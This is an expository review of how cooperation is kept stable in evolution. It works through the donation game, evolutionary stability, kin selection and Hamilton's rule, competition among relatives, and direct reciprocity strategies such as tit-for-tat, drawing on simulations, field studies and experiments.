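# Indirect reciprocity and reputation compared with kin selection, direct reciprocity, punishment and group selection as ways of keeping cooperation stable

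## Why costly help is a puzzle, and what stability means

In evolutionary biology and game theory, cooperation is behaviour that benefits someone else, often at some loss to the helper. Vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for group members that have not. Sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's offspring, and people give money to strangers they will never meet. Natural selection favours traits that leave their bearers with more descendants, so a tendency to help others at a loss to oneself ought to die out. The biologist E. O. Wilson, quoted in Foster (2008), called this the central theoretical problem of sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. The proposed solutions all describe a way for helpers to end up better off than those who refuse to help. In one of them, indirect reciprocity, helpers benefit through their reputation, because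 people help those who have a record of helping others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003), an organism behaves altruistically in the biological sense when it benefits others at a cost to itself, with both measured in reproductive fitness, the expected number of offspring. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its group but draws the predator's attention to itself, so the call counts as altruism whatever the monkey's motive. The puzzle is why any monkey calls, since one that keeps quiet still hears the others' calls and runs less risk.

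Whether help counts as altruism depends on the period over which its costs and benefits are counted. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, count effects over a whole lifetime and sort social behaviour into four kinds: mutual benefit (both parties gain), selfishness (the actor gains and the recipient loses), altruism (the actor loses and the recipient gains) and spite (both lose). By this definition, a bat that gives blood tonight and gets more back next month is not altruistic. Some writers on human cooperation, including the economists Ernst Fehr and Herbert Gintis, count short-term costs, so for them the same gift is altruism. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* suggests that this difference may be one reason why some authors see widespread altruism between unrelated people and others call the same behaviour mutually beneficial. Below, "costly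 help" means help that costs the giver at the time, whether or not the giver gets anything back.

### The donation game

The simplest model of costly help is the donation game. One player, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is greater than c. Many papers call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting". Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and each of two players has a turn as donor. If both help, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2, and if both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the refuser gains 3. This is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), yet both do worse if they both refuse than if they both help.

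Now take a well-mixed population of N players, meaning that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and let i of them be helpers. A helper can receive help from the i − 1 other helpers among its N − 1 possible partners. A refuser can receive it from all i. Their average payoffs are:

- helper: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- refuser: bi/(N − 1)

Subtracting the first from the second gives c + b/(N − 1), which is positive however many helpers there are. The term b/(N − 1) arises because helpers cannot help themselves, and in a large population it all but vanishes, leaving a gap of c. The average payoff across the whole population is (b − c)i/N, which rises with every additional helper. For 101 players, with b = 3 and c = 1:

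| Helpers | Payoff of a helper | Payoff of a refuser | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 1.98 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If players reproduce according to payoff, the population moves down the table. Refusers become more common at every step, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 0. Selection makes everyone worse off, which is possible because each strategy's success depends on how many others use it.

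The usual equation for such a process in a large population, the replicator dynamics, has each strategy grow or shrink in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average. If x is the share of helpers, it reduces to

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x).

The benefit b cancels out because refusers are just as likely as helpers to receive help. Helpers would disappear at the same speed whether that help was worth 3 or 3,000 to the recipient.

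This argument does not require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" in these models can also mean change in beliefs and norms over time. People copy behaviour that seems to succeed, and payoff then stands for whatever makes a person worth copying. The algebra is the same, but imitation can work much faster than reproduction and may favour different behaviour.

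The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) analyses a version in which each of n players may give up c to add b to a common pool, which all n share equally. Suppose three members of a group of six contribute, again with b = 3 and c = 1. The pool holds 9, so everyone receives 1.5, and contributors are left with 0.5 after subtracting c. If all six contributed, each would have 2. But each contribution returns only b/n = 0.5 to the player who makes it, so contributing loses that player 0.5 whatever the other five do.

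In a group of two, however, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor. In a mixed pair the contributor still finishes behind its partner, with 0.5 against 1.5, but it would have had nothing if it had also held back. Fletcher and Doebeli use the established term "weak altruism" for contributions that repay the contributor in this way, and "strong altruism" for those that do not. When groups form at random, weak altruism spreads and strong altruism dies out, although contributors do worse than the rest within any mixed group. Whether weak altruism counts as altruism depends on the definition, because it leaves the actor worse off relative to its group but not in absolute terms.

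### What stability means

An unconditional helper loses to refusers in a well-mixed population. A conditional helper is more careful and helps unless it recognises its partner as a refuser. It recognises refusers only some of the time, but it never mistakes another helper for one. How it recognises refusers does not matter yet.

The standard test of whether such a strategy can last is evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Write π(A|B) for the payoff of A against B. Maynard Smith's definition says that S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either

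π(S|S) > π(M|S), or π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M).

The first condition usually decides whether S is stable, because a rare mutant meets almost nobody but S. The second matters only when the first gives a tie, and it compares payoffs in the few meetings with mutants. Refusing is stable against helping, because a refuser among refusers gets 0 and a helper among them gets −1. Unconditional helping is not stable, because a refuser among helpers gets 3 while the helpers get 2.

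Suppose conditional helpers recognise a refuser 40 per cent of the time. They earn 2 from each other, while a refuser among them receives help 60 per cent of the time and earns 1.8, so they are narrowly stable against refusers. If they recognise refusers 80 per cent of the time, the refuser earns only 0.6 and they are stable by a wider margin. Refusing is also stable in both cases, so where the population ends up depends on where it starts. The tipping point is the share of conditional helpers above which they earn more than refusers on average. Setting the two average payoffs equal puts it at three quarters of the population with 40 per cent recognition and one eighth with 80 per cent.

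The set of starting mixtures from which a population moves towards a strategy is that strategy's basin of attraction, and of two stable strategies the one with the larger basin is risk-dominant. To find it, compare their payoffs in a population split half and half. S is risk-dominant if

π(S|S) + π(S|M) > π(M|S) + π(M|M).

The conditional helpers do better in this comparison at 80 per cent recognition, with 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 against 0.6, but worse at 40 per cent, with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 against 1.8. Calling a form of cooperation "stable" can therefore mean little without saying how large its basin is.

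Stability can also fail without any invader doing better. If strategies A and B earn the same, so that π(A|A) = π(B|A) = π(A|B) = π(B|B), selection favours neither, and their numbers change only by chance, which is called neutral drift. A single neutral newcomer in a population of N has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Unconditional helpers are neutral newcomers among conditional helpers, because without refusers everyone helps everyone and earns 2. The tie-break in Maynard Smith's definition then fails, so conditional helping is not strictly evolutionarily stable if unconditional helping is possible.

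Whether a strategy is stable depends on which alternatives the model includes. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated a population of 20 in which players met repeatedly and used one of three strategies: always help, always refuse, or tit-for-tat, which helps first and then copies the partner's last move. The population spent much of its time as a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional helpers, with everybody helping. But the share of unconditional helpers could drift upwards, and once it was high enough, refusers invaded easily. When García and Traulsen added all the other strategies that respond to a partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably.

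### Resisting refusers and arising among them

Evolutionary stability describes a population in which everybody already uses the strategy. It doesn't explain how the strategy became common, which is usually the harder problem. A lone conditional helper among refusers gets no help, and loses a little each time it fails to recognise a refuser. Even if it recognises refusers 80 per cent of the time, its average payoff is −0.2, while theirs is 0.

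Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, found the same asymmetry in a model where people contribute to a public good and then use reputation to decide whom to aid. Players who aided only those with a good record in both parts of the game could keep out rare refusers, but they could invade a population of refusers only if they arrived as a group.

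Chance can sometimes get a single mutant over the barrier. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example in which one tit-for-tat player among 99 refusers has a 0.013 chance of taking over the population. That is higher than the 0.01 chance for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage, but it still amounts to only about one success in 77 attempts.

It also assumes that tit-for-tat can appear fully formed. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, dropped that assumption. They simulated robots controlled by artificial neural networks, which foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck. A partner could free a stuck robot five times faster than it would free itself, but lost foraging time by doing so. Each robot had a memory of how often its partner had helped. In 10 runs of 2,000 generations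 with unrelated partners, helping stayed very low and did not depend on the partner's past help. When André and Nolfi bred a reciprocating robot by artificial selection and added about one per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

So reciprocity could survive in that world but could not get started. The reciprocator they bred that was most like a selfish robot still differed from it at 15 places in its network, and the intermediate versions did badly. Some were so drawn to their partners that they neglected to forage. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help without such assistance. These results come from one robot design, and André and Nolfi accept that reciprocity has evolved in some species. The number of changes needed probably matters less for people, who can invent or copy a whole strategy at once, although the first person to adopt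 it still has nobody to reciprocate with.

### What the answers have in common

In a well-mixed population b dropped out because helpers and refusers were equally likely to receive help. Any solution has to break that equality. Let p_H be the chance that a helper receives help and p_R the chance that a refuser does. If helpers always pay c, they do better than refusers when bp_H − c > bp_R, or

p_H − p_R > c/b.

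With b = 3 and c = 1, a helper's chance of receiving help must exceed a refuser's by more than a third. In the public goods game with six players, a contributor's five partners must include, on average, more than one extra contributor compared with a refuser's. Fletcher and Doebeli call this association between helping and receiving help "assortment" and argue that it is the most basic requirement for altruism to evolve. In their account, the helpers need not be related, or even share the gene for helping, so long as enough help reaches those who carry it. They admit that this leaves open the harder question of what produces the assortment.

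There are five main answers. Kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964, directs help to relatives, who are more likely than chance to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule has relatedness in place of the p_H − p_R above. In direct reciprocity, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 and the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, people help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, which depends on their knowing one another's reputations often enough. The biologist Richard Alexander came up with the idea, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund turned it into a mathematical model. Punishment, which Fehr and his fellow economist Simon Gächter studied in experiments, penalizes people who refuse to help, but it allows second-order free riding, in which people help but leave the punishing to others. Group selection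 goes back to Darwin, who suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members aided one another would defeat other tribes. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson revived the idea in biology, and Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich defend a cultural version in which norms spread because the groups that hold them do better.

More than one of these mechanisms can favor the same act. A bat that feeds its sister may be helping copies of its own genes and also making itself more likely to be fed on a night when it finds no food.

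## Kin selection: helping relatives

A gene that makes a parent feed its young can spread because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton (1964) pointed out in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* that the same argument applies to other relatives. A full sibling is as likely as a son or daughter to carry the copy. For a half-sibling the chance is one quarter, and for a first cousin one eighth. Kin selection can therefore spread a gene that makes its carriers help relatives, even if the carriers leave fewer offspring.

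### Hamilton's rule

A simplified version of Hamilton's derivation counts copies of a gene. Suppose each individual carries one copy of every gene, and a share p of the population carries H, which makes its carriers help. A carrier gives up c offspring so that a relative can have b more. All c of the lost offspring would have carried H. The relative has H through their common ancestor with probability r, the relatedness between them. Otherwise the relative has H with probability p, like a random member of the population. So b[r + (1 − r)p] of the extra offspring carry H.

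H becomes more common if its net gain in copies exceeds its present share of the b − c offspring that the act adds to the population:

b[r + (1 − r)p] − c > p(b − c).

Collecting terms gives (1 − p)(rb − c) > 0, and since 1 − p is positive, this is Hamilton's rule:

rb > c.

The share p has dropped out, so the rule is the same whether the gene is rare or common. The part of the benefit that goes to unrelated genes adds copies in the proportions the population already has. Hamilton called this the diluting effect. It changes how fast H spreads or declines, but not which of the two happens.

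With b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.5 for a full sibling, 0.75 for a half-sibling and 0.375 for a first cousin, so selection favors helping only the full sibling. For selection to favor helping, b must be more than twice c for full siblings, four times c for half-siblings and eight times c for first cousins. Selection can favor helping more distant relatives when c is very small relative to b. Hamilton's example was grooming, in which an animal spends a little effort removing parasites from places another animal cannot reach on its own body. The rule also limits selfishness, because selection favors taking from a full sibling only if the taker can use more than half of what the sibling loses.

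Relatedness supplies the gap between a helper's and a refuser's chance of receiving help. If x is the share of helpers, a helper's relative is a helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a refuser's relative with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (rb − c)x(1 − x).

For siblings with b = 3 and c = 1, this is positive at every x between 0 and 1, so there is no tipping point and rare helpers can spread among refusers. This fits André and Nolfi's robots, which evolved to help when their partners were clones. Hamilton noted an exception for the very first carrier, whose siblings may lack the new mutation.

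Selection tends to increase what Hamilton called inclusive fitness. This is an individual's own offspring, excluding the effects of other individuals' help or harm, plus the effects of its behaviour on its relatives' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness, r. Without the exclusion, a nephew born because of his aunt's help could count once for his father and again for her. Alan Grafen, Stuart West and Andy Gardner, among the main defenders of this view, hold that organisms should appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens (2016) point out in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* that Hamilton's derivation assumed that costs and benefits simply add up. Biologists disagree about how much the more general versions of his rule explain and whether group selection is the same process described differently.

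### What relatedness measures

Any two people have more than 99 per cent of their DNA in common, which might seem to make everyone a near-perfect relative. But a gene gains from help only if the help reaches its carriers more often than a random gift would. If a carrier's help goes to another carrier with probability Q, then

r = (Q − p)/(1 − p).

When a fifth of the population has the gene, a carrier's full sibling has it with probability 0.6, so r = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. When 99 per cent have it, the probability is 0.995 for the sibling and 0.99 for a stranger, so r is still 0.5 for the sibling and 0 for the stranger. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, a study of an ethnic group in south-west China, explains that relatedness can also be negative. If a fifth of the population has the gene but only a tenth of the people carriers help have it, r is −0.125, and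 helping makes the gene rarer even if carriers lose nothing by helping.

So r is a statistical association. A family tree is one way to predict it, but anything else that brings carriers of a gene together can also create it. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) imagined a group of linked genes that gave their carriers a visible feature, the ability to notice it in others and a tendency to help those who had it. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that produces a green beard and kindness towards others with green beards. It is easy to exploit, because a mutant with the beard but not the kindness receives help without giving any. According to the Mosuo study, common descent has the further advantage of making relatives about equally related across the whole genome, so adaptations that depend on many genes can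 evolve.

### Recognising relatives, or staying near them

Some animals can use cues that go with kinship to recognise relatives. Hamilton's best evidence came from Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls. Parents accept strange chicks for two or three days after their own hatch, but they drive such chicks away by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to within four days.

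The cues animals use to recognize kin are often crude. Social insects distinguish nest-mates from outsiders, but *Biased escorts* notes that they typically do not distinguish closer from more distant relatives within the nest. Hamilton expected selection for these finer distinctions to weaken quickly as relatives become more distant. He calculated that an animal that stops helping half-siblings and helps only full siblings gains more than four times as much as one that stops helping half-cousins and helps only full cousins.

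Animals can also help relatives without recognizing them. If the young settle close to where they were born, neighbours tend to be relatives, and an animal that helps whoever is nearest will mostly help kin. Hamilton called such populations "viscous" and expected helping to be most common in them. Because this kind of helping requires no recognition, the idea could even explain cooperation between microbes.

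### When relatives compete

When animals stay near where they were born, their help is more likely to reach relatives, but they also compete with those relatives, as Hamilton had partly seen. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that in a simple model this competition completely cancels the advantage of helping relatives.

In Taylor's model, N females breed on each patch of habitat. A female who helps has c fewer offspring, but her help produces b extra offspring, divided equally among all N females, including her. A share s of the young stay on the patch and the rest move to distant patches. The young on each patch then compete for N breeding places, and the cycle starts again.

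In the asexual version, a helper loses c offspring with relatedness 1 and gains b offspring with average relatedness R, where R includes her own young. But the b − c additional offspring need somewhere to breed. A share s of them stay and displace other young, a share s of whom are also local, with average relatedness R to the helper. The net effect on inclusive fitness is therefore

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

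R itself depends on s. Two young born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they do not, both mothers were born there with probability s², and the young then have average relatedness R. Hence R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)s²R. Substituting this into the expression above makes s disappear from the condition, and helping spreads only if

b/N > c.

The table gives the accounts for b = 3, c = 1 and five females per patch:

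| Young that stay | R | bR − c | Loss through competition | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.38 |
| 90% | 0.57 | +0.70 | 0.92 | −0.22 |

Helping fails to spread in the last row, even though relatedness alone would predict that it should. The helpers' extra young take too many places from other relatives. Helping can spread only if the helper's own share of the benefit makes up for what she gives up, as in Fletcher and Doebeli's weak altruism, so limited dispersal does nothing to favor it.

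One way to describe Taylor's result is that females compete with the neighbours they help. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still holds if r measures how much more closely the recipient is related to the helper than local competitors are.

The cancellation depends on when and where competition happens. Taylor found that help among young just before they disperse can spread even if it lowers the helper's own fitness overall, because many of the extra survivors leave. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, list other ways to restore the gain. Groups may grow or expand into empty sites, relatives may move together and found a new group, or one sex may disperse more than the other.

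In Kanwal and Gardner's model, individuals can respond to crowding. Selection favours leaving crowded patches until every patch keeps the same number of young, so helping produces extra young that move away rather than displace relatives. If each patch has five breeders and half of all dispersers die on the way, helping can spread when the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, is below 0.41. If everyone leaves with the same fixed probability, the limit is 0.2. Help with b = 3 and c = 1, a ratio of 0.33, therefore evolves when individuals respond to crowding but not when dispersal is fixed. Many animals leave crowded places, though some are drawn to them. Kanwal and Gardner know of no species in which researchers have clearly shown that helping leads to dispersal, which then weakens competition.

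### Measuring the rule in the wild

Relatedness is fairly easy to estimate from genetic markers. Costs and benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on what would have happened without the help. Male wild turkeys are a relatively simple case. Some court females in partnerships, where the subordinate male helps the dominant one and fathers no offspring. The subordinate's cost is the number of offspring he would have fathered by displaying alone. For kin selection to favor helping between full brothers, the partnership would have to add more than two offspring to the dominant male's total for each one the subordinate gave up. Krakauer (2005), in *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, measured relatedness and reproductive success genetically and found that the subordinates' indirect gain exceeded their cost.

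In social species, an animal that raises an orphan may also benefit from living in a larger group, which makes the effect of kin selection harder to isolate. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by studying Yukon squirrels that live alone on separate territories. Among 2,230 litters over 19 years, there were five adoptions, all by relatives. Each adopted juvenile had two to four nursing females nearby, only one of them kin, so random adoption would have produced five adoptions by kin about 1 per cent of the time. In 29 other litters, the mother died and nobody adopted the young, although a nursing female lived nearby. Only two of those litters had a nursing relative within reach.

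Gorrell and colleagues took b to be the adopted juvenile's chance of surviving until the next spring. For c they used the fall in survival among the adopter's own young, multiplied by her relatedness of one half to them. Adoption satisfied Hamilton's rule in all five cases, and would have violated it in the two cases where a relative did not adopt. The margins are less impressive than the consistency of the results. Two adopters had just lost their own litters, so c was zero and any relatedness was enough. Two more adoptions satisfied the rule by only 0.0002. The fifth adopter had four young of her own, and her adoption satisfied the rule because a genetic estimate put r at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.16. It would not have done so at 0.25, the minimum from the maternal family tree. The preference for relatives is stronger evidence for kin selection than these calculations. It also contrasts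 with the adoptions described in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, where about 3 per cent of young changed mothers, the adopters were not close relatives, and mistaken identity seems the most likely explanation.

Helpers do not always choose kin, even in species that fit Hamilton's rule. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) found that birds that fed others' chicks survived less well, but that the additional related young outweighed this loss. A substantial share of helpers still fed unrelated broods.

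*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) collected 12 field studies that estimated r, b and c. Ten found true altruism, in which the helper lost offspring overall. Of those, five satisfied the rule, three satisfied it only in some years or group sizes, one was neutral and one did not satisfy it. In one of the mixed cases, female paper wasps gained by joining another female's nest when the group was small, but not in a year when drought seems to have made shared nests less productive. The study that did not satisfy the rule was of a sweat bee whose workers gained too little to make up for not breeding alone, perhaps because the queen manipulated them.

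*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* objects that such studies do not strictly test the rule. They usually start with a behaviour that already exists, assume selection favoured it and check whether the estimates agree. A stricter test would follow changes over generations. Bourke also thinks researchers still need to show that social behaviour in bees and wasps becomes more common where the rule holds and rarer where it does not. Artificial evolution makes this easier. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* used evolving robots, and the original rule predicted the outcome every time, even though the robots violated several of its assumptions.

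### Insect colonies, families and strangers

Kin selection has been most useful in explaining sterile workers. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs and pass identical genes to all their daughters. If a queen mates once, her daughters are therefore related to each other by 3/4, but each would be related to a daughter of her own by only 1/2. Hamilton suggested that this made raising sisters an unusually effective way for workers to pass on their genes. But workers are related to their brothers by only 1/4, so their average relatedness to equal numbers of brothers and sisters is 1/2, the same as to a daughter. Multiple mating lowers relatedness further. If n males contribute equally, sisters are related by (1/2)(1/2 + 1/n), which is 5/16 for a honeybee queen with about eight mates.

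Later work emphasises monogamy. If both parents mate only with each other for life, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. She therefore gains genetically by staying if her help adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. According to Bourke, comparisons across species support this explanation for ants, bees and wasps, and also show that helping at the nest or den evolved more readily in birds and mammals whose mothers mated with few males. Honeybee queens mate with many males, but this is less of an exception than it seems if their ancestors were monogamous, because specialised workers cannot easily return to breeding.

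Kin selection cannot explain costly help when r is zero, because rb is then zero however large b is. Yet people donate blood to patients they will never meet and stop to help strangers on the road.

One reply is that human psychology evolved in small groups. If most people nearby were relatives or lifelong companions, a general readiness to help would usually have been advantageous, but in a modern city the same readiness is misdirected towards strangers. The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism* describes an early version of the first step. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that in very small communities help would tend to reach relatives without anyone calculating. The kangaroos suggest that misdirected care does occur in nature.

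Living in small groups is not enough to support this argument. According to Taylor's result, living among relatives does not favour indiscriminate help unless something also reduces the competition between them. It is also unclear whether early humans rarely met non-relatives, since the camps of present-day foragers include many people who are not close kin. If helping the wrong people reduced fitness, selection should have made humans discriminate, as it did with gulls. In Mosuo villages, costly cooperation does go mainly to kin. Someone who knowingly helps a stranger has not mistaken the stranger for a relative. The argument is more plausible if the mistake is about whether the two will meet again, because someone who seems to be passing through may turn out to be a neighbour who can return the favour.

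## Direct reciprocity: helping those who help you

Trivers's best-known example, from 1971, is a drowning man. Suppose he has a one-half chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and one rescue in twenty ends with both men drowning. A stranger who jumps in takes a 5 per cent risk of dying and gains nothing from the rescue itself. But if the rescued man later does the same for him, each has swapped a one-half chance of dying for about a one-tenth chance. This can work between non-relatives, provided they meet again and anyone who takes help without returning it loses out later.

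### Tit-for-tat against constant refusal

Axelrod and Hamilton turned this into a repeated game in 1981. In each round both players choose whether to help, and after each round there is a chance w that the same two meet again, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Tit-for-tat players help each other throughout. Against someone who always refuses, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round and then refuses too. The total payoffs to the player on the left are:

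| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Constant refusal | b | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is stable against refusers if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. Multiplying out gives b − c > b − bw, or

w > c/b.

This is the general condition from the first section. Among tit-for-tat players, a helper receives help in every round, while a refuser receives it only in the first, which is on average a share 1 − w of the rounds. The difference between the shares of rounds in which they receive help is therefore w.

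For tit-for-tat to be risk-dominant, its row in the table must add up to more than the refuser's row: (b − c)/(1 − w) − c > b. That gives

w > 2c/(b + c).

If helping gives the recipient a benefit b = 3 at a cost to the helper of c = 1, tit-for-tat is stable against players who always refuse to help when w, the probability of another round, is above one third. It is risk-dominant when w is above one half. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each over an average of ten rounds, while a refuser who meets one of them earns 3. Tit-for-tat does better than refusing once its share of the population exceeds c(1 − w)/[(b − c)w], which is three quarters at w = 0.4, one eighth at w = 0.8 and one eighteenth at w = 0.9.

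A lone tit-for-tat player among refusers still loses. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that the first reciprocators might have been relatives or might have lived close together. At w = 0.9, tit-for-tat players in a small cluster need only one in 21 of their meetings to be with each other to do better than the refusers around them, because the gain from one long partnership makes up for the losses from 20 failed ones.

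### What a single mistake does

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, both of which it won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. But many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had written programs that cooperated well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. It also finished outside the top sixteen in a tournament of 272 programs with no flipped moves.

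Its weakness is that it can't tell a mistake from a betrayal. Suppose players A and B have been helping each other, and A then refuses by accident:

| Rule both players use | Mistake | Next round | Round after | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A refuses, B helps | A helps, B refuses | A refuses, B helps | A helps, B refuses |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B forgives | A refuses, B helps | Both help | Both help | Both help |
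| Win-stay, lose-shift | A refuses, B helps | Both refuse | Both help | Both help |

Under tit-for-tat, B copies A's mistaken refusal while A copies B's help, and they keep taking turns refusing until another mistake happens. That mistake may restore mutual help or lead to mutual refusal. In a long enough game, each player helps only half the time, however rare mistakes are. With b = 3 and c = 1, each averages 1 per round instead of 2.

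Generous tit-for-tat always returns help and, after a refusal, still helps with probability 1 − c/b, here two thirds. B therefore forgives A's mistake two times out of three. If B retaliates, A forgives with the same probability, so each mistake causes only half a retaliation on average.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives only two thirds of the time because, if it forgave more often, constant refusal would do better against it. Let p be the chance that a player helps after receiving help and q the chance that it helps after a refusal. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that in an endless game, one extra act of help to such a player takes c from the helper and brings back b(p − q). Helping is therefore worthwhile only if p − q exceeds c/b. For generous tit-for-tat, p − q is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is exactly at that limit.

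Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, found all the strategies of this kind that are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching when everyone else uses them. In the donation game their theorem leaves three sorts:

- Players who always refuse each other: q = 0, and p is at most c/b.
- Players who always help each other: p = 1, and q is at most 1 − c/b.
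- Players with p − q exactly equal to c/b, against whom every strategy earns the same.

Tit-for-tat is the strictest member of the second group, and generous tit-for-tat is the most forgiving. Being an equilibrium is a weaker property than evolutionary stability, so unconditional helpers can still spread among these strategies by random drift.

Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move. It repeats that move if the partner helped and changes it if the partner refused. After A's mistake, A has done well and refuses again, while B has done badly and switches to refusing. Both then do badly, so both switch back to helping. This rule has an advantage over the other two when unconditional helpers drift into the population, because if it refuses one of them by accident, it keeps refusing and earns more than they do. The drift that undid cooperation in García and Traulsen's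 simulations is therefore harder to start. The rule does poorly against constant refusers because it helps them every other round. It also needs longer partnerships. A player who refuses once saves c now but loses a round of mutual help, worth b − c, if the two meet again. So w has to exceed c/(b − c), which is one half in the example.

### How reciprocators come and go

In older simulations, populations tended to swing between helping and refusing, or to get stuck at refusing unless helpers gave up very little. Nowak (2026) found in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that much of this came from simulating small populations with few mutations. With 100 players, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1,000 players and a 1 per cent mutation rate, nearly everybody helped nearly all the time. Cooperation survived even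 when c was 99.7 per cent of b.

In the simulations, populations usually lose cooperation through the same drift towards unconditional help, and regain it when mutation produces a few players close to tit-for-tat, who spread as a cluster. More mutation therefore shortens the uncooperative periods in populations of any size. In large populations it can also lengthen the cooperative ones, because a varied mix of reciprocators drifts towards unconditional help more slowly.

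This helps explain how reciprocity gets started, but the model makes the first step easy. Nowak's mutants can adopt any strategy in a single step, and disproportionately often they adopt one close to an extreme such as tit-for-tat. When he drew mutants evenly from all possible strategies, the populations did much worse. André and Nolfi's robots could become reciprocators only through many small changes, and they never did. Most of the simulations also use games that never end. In a game that could end, the w > c/b rule means that cooperation at a cost of 99.7 per cent of the benefit would require a chance of more than 99.7 per cent that partners play another round.

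Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who learn instead of copying or breeding. Each of 2,500 players repeatedly changed its p and q in whatever direction most improved its own payoff. When all learned at the same speed, everyone ended up refusing. When speeds varied, the population settled at generous tit-for-tat. In both cases forgiveness collapsed first, because it lowered a player's payoff against a random mixture of strategies. But slow learners still had a high p at that point, which made returning help worthwhile for the rest. After random disturbances, populations with mixed speeds recovered in all 500 simulations and those with uniform speeds in none. Small random errors in learning had a similar effect, so varied speeds are not essential. At some low ratios of b to c, however, no amount of variation produced cooperation.

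### People in repeated games

Economists test the theory by paying people to play a Prisoner's Dilemma that continues after each round with a known probability, which is w. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants played several repeated games, changing partners between them. The survey's estimates for one set of payoffs, equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, give the share of people who help in the first round:

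| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People new to the repeated game hardly respond to w, the probability of another round. With practice they learn to help when the partnership is likely to last and to refuse when it isn't. Experiments from around 1980 had found only a weak effect of w, probably because each participant played just one game per condition.

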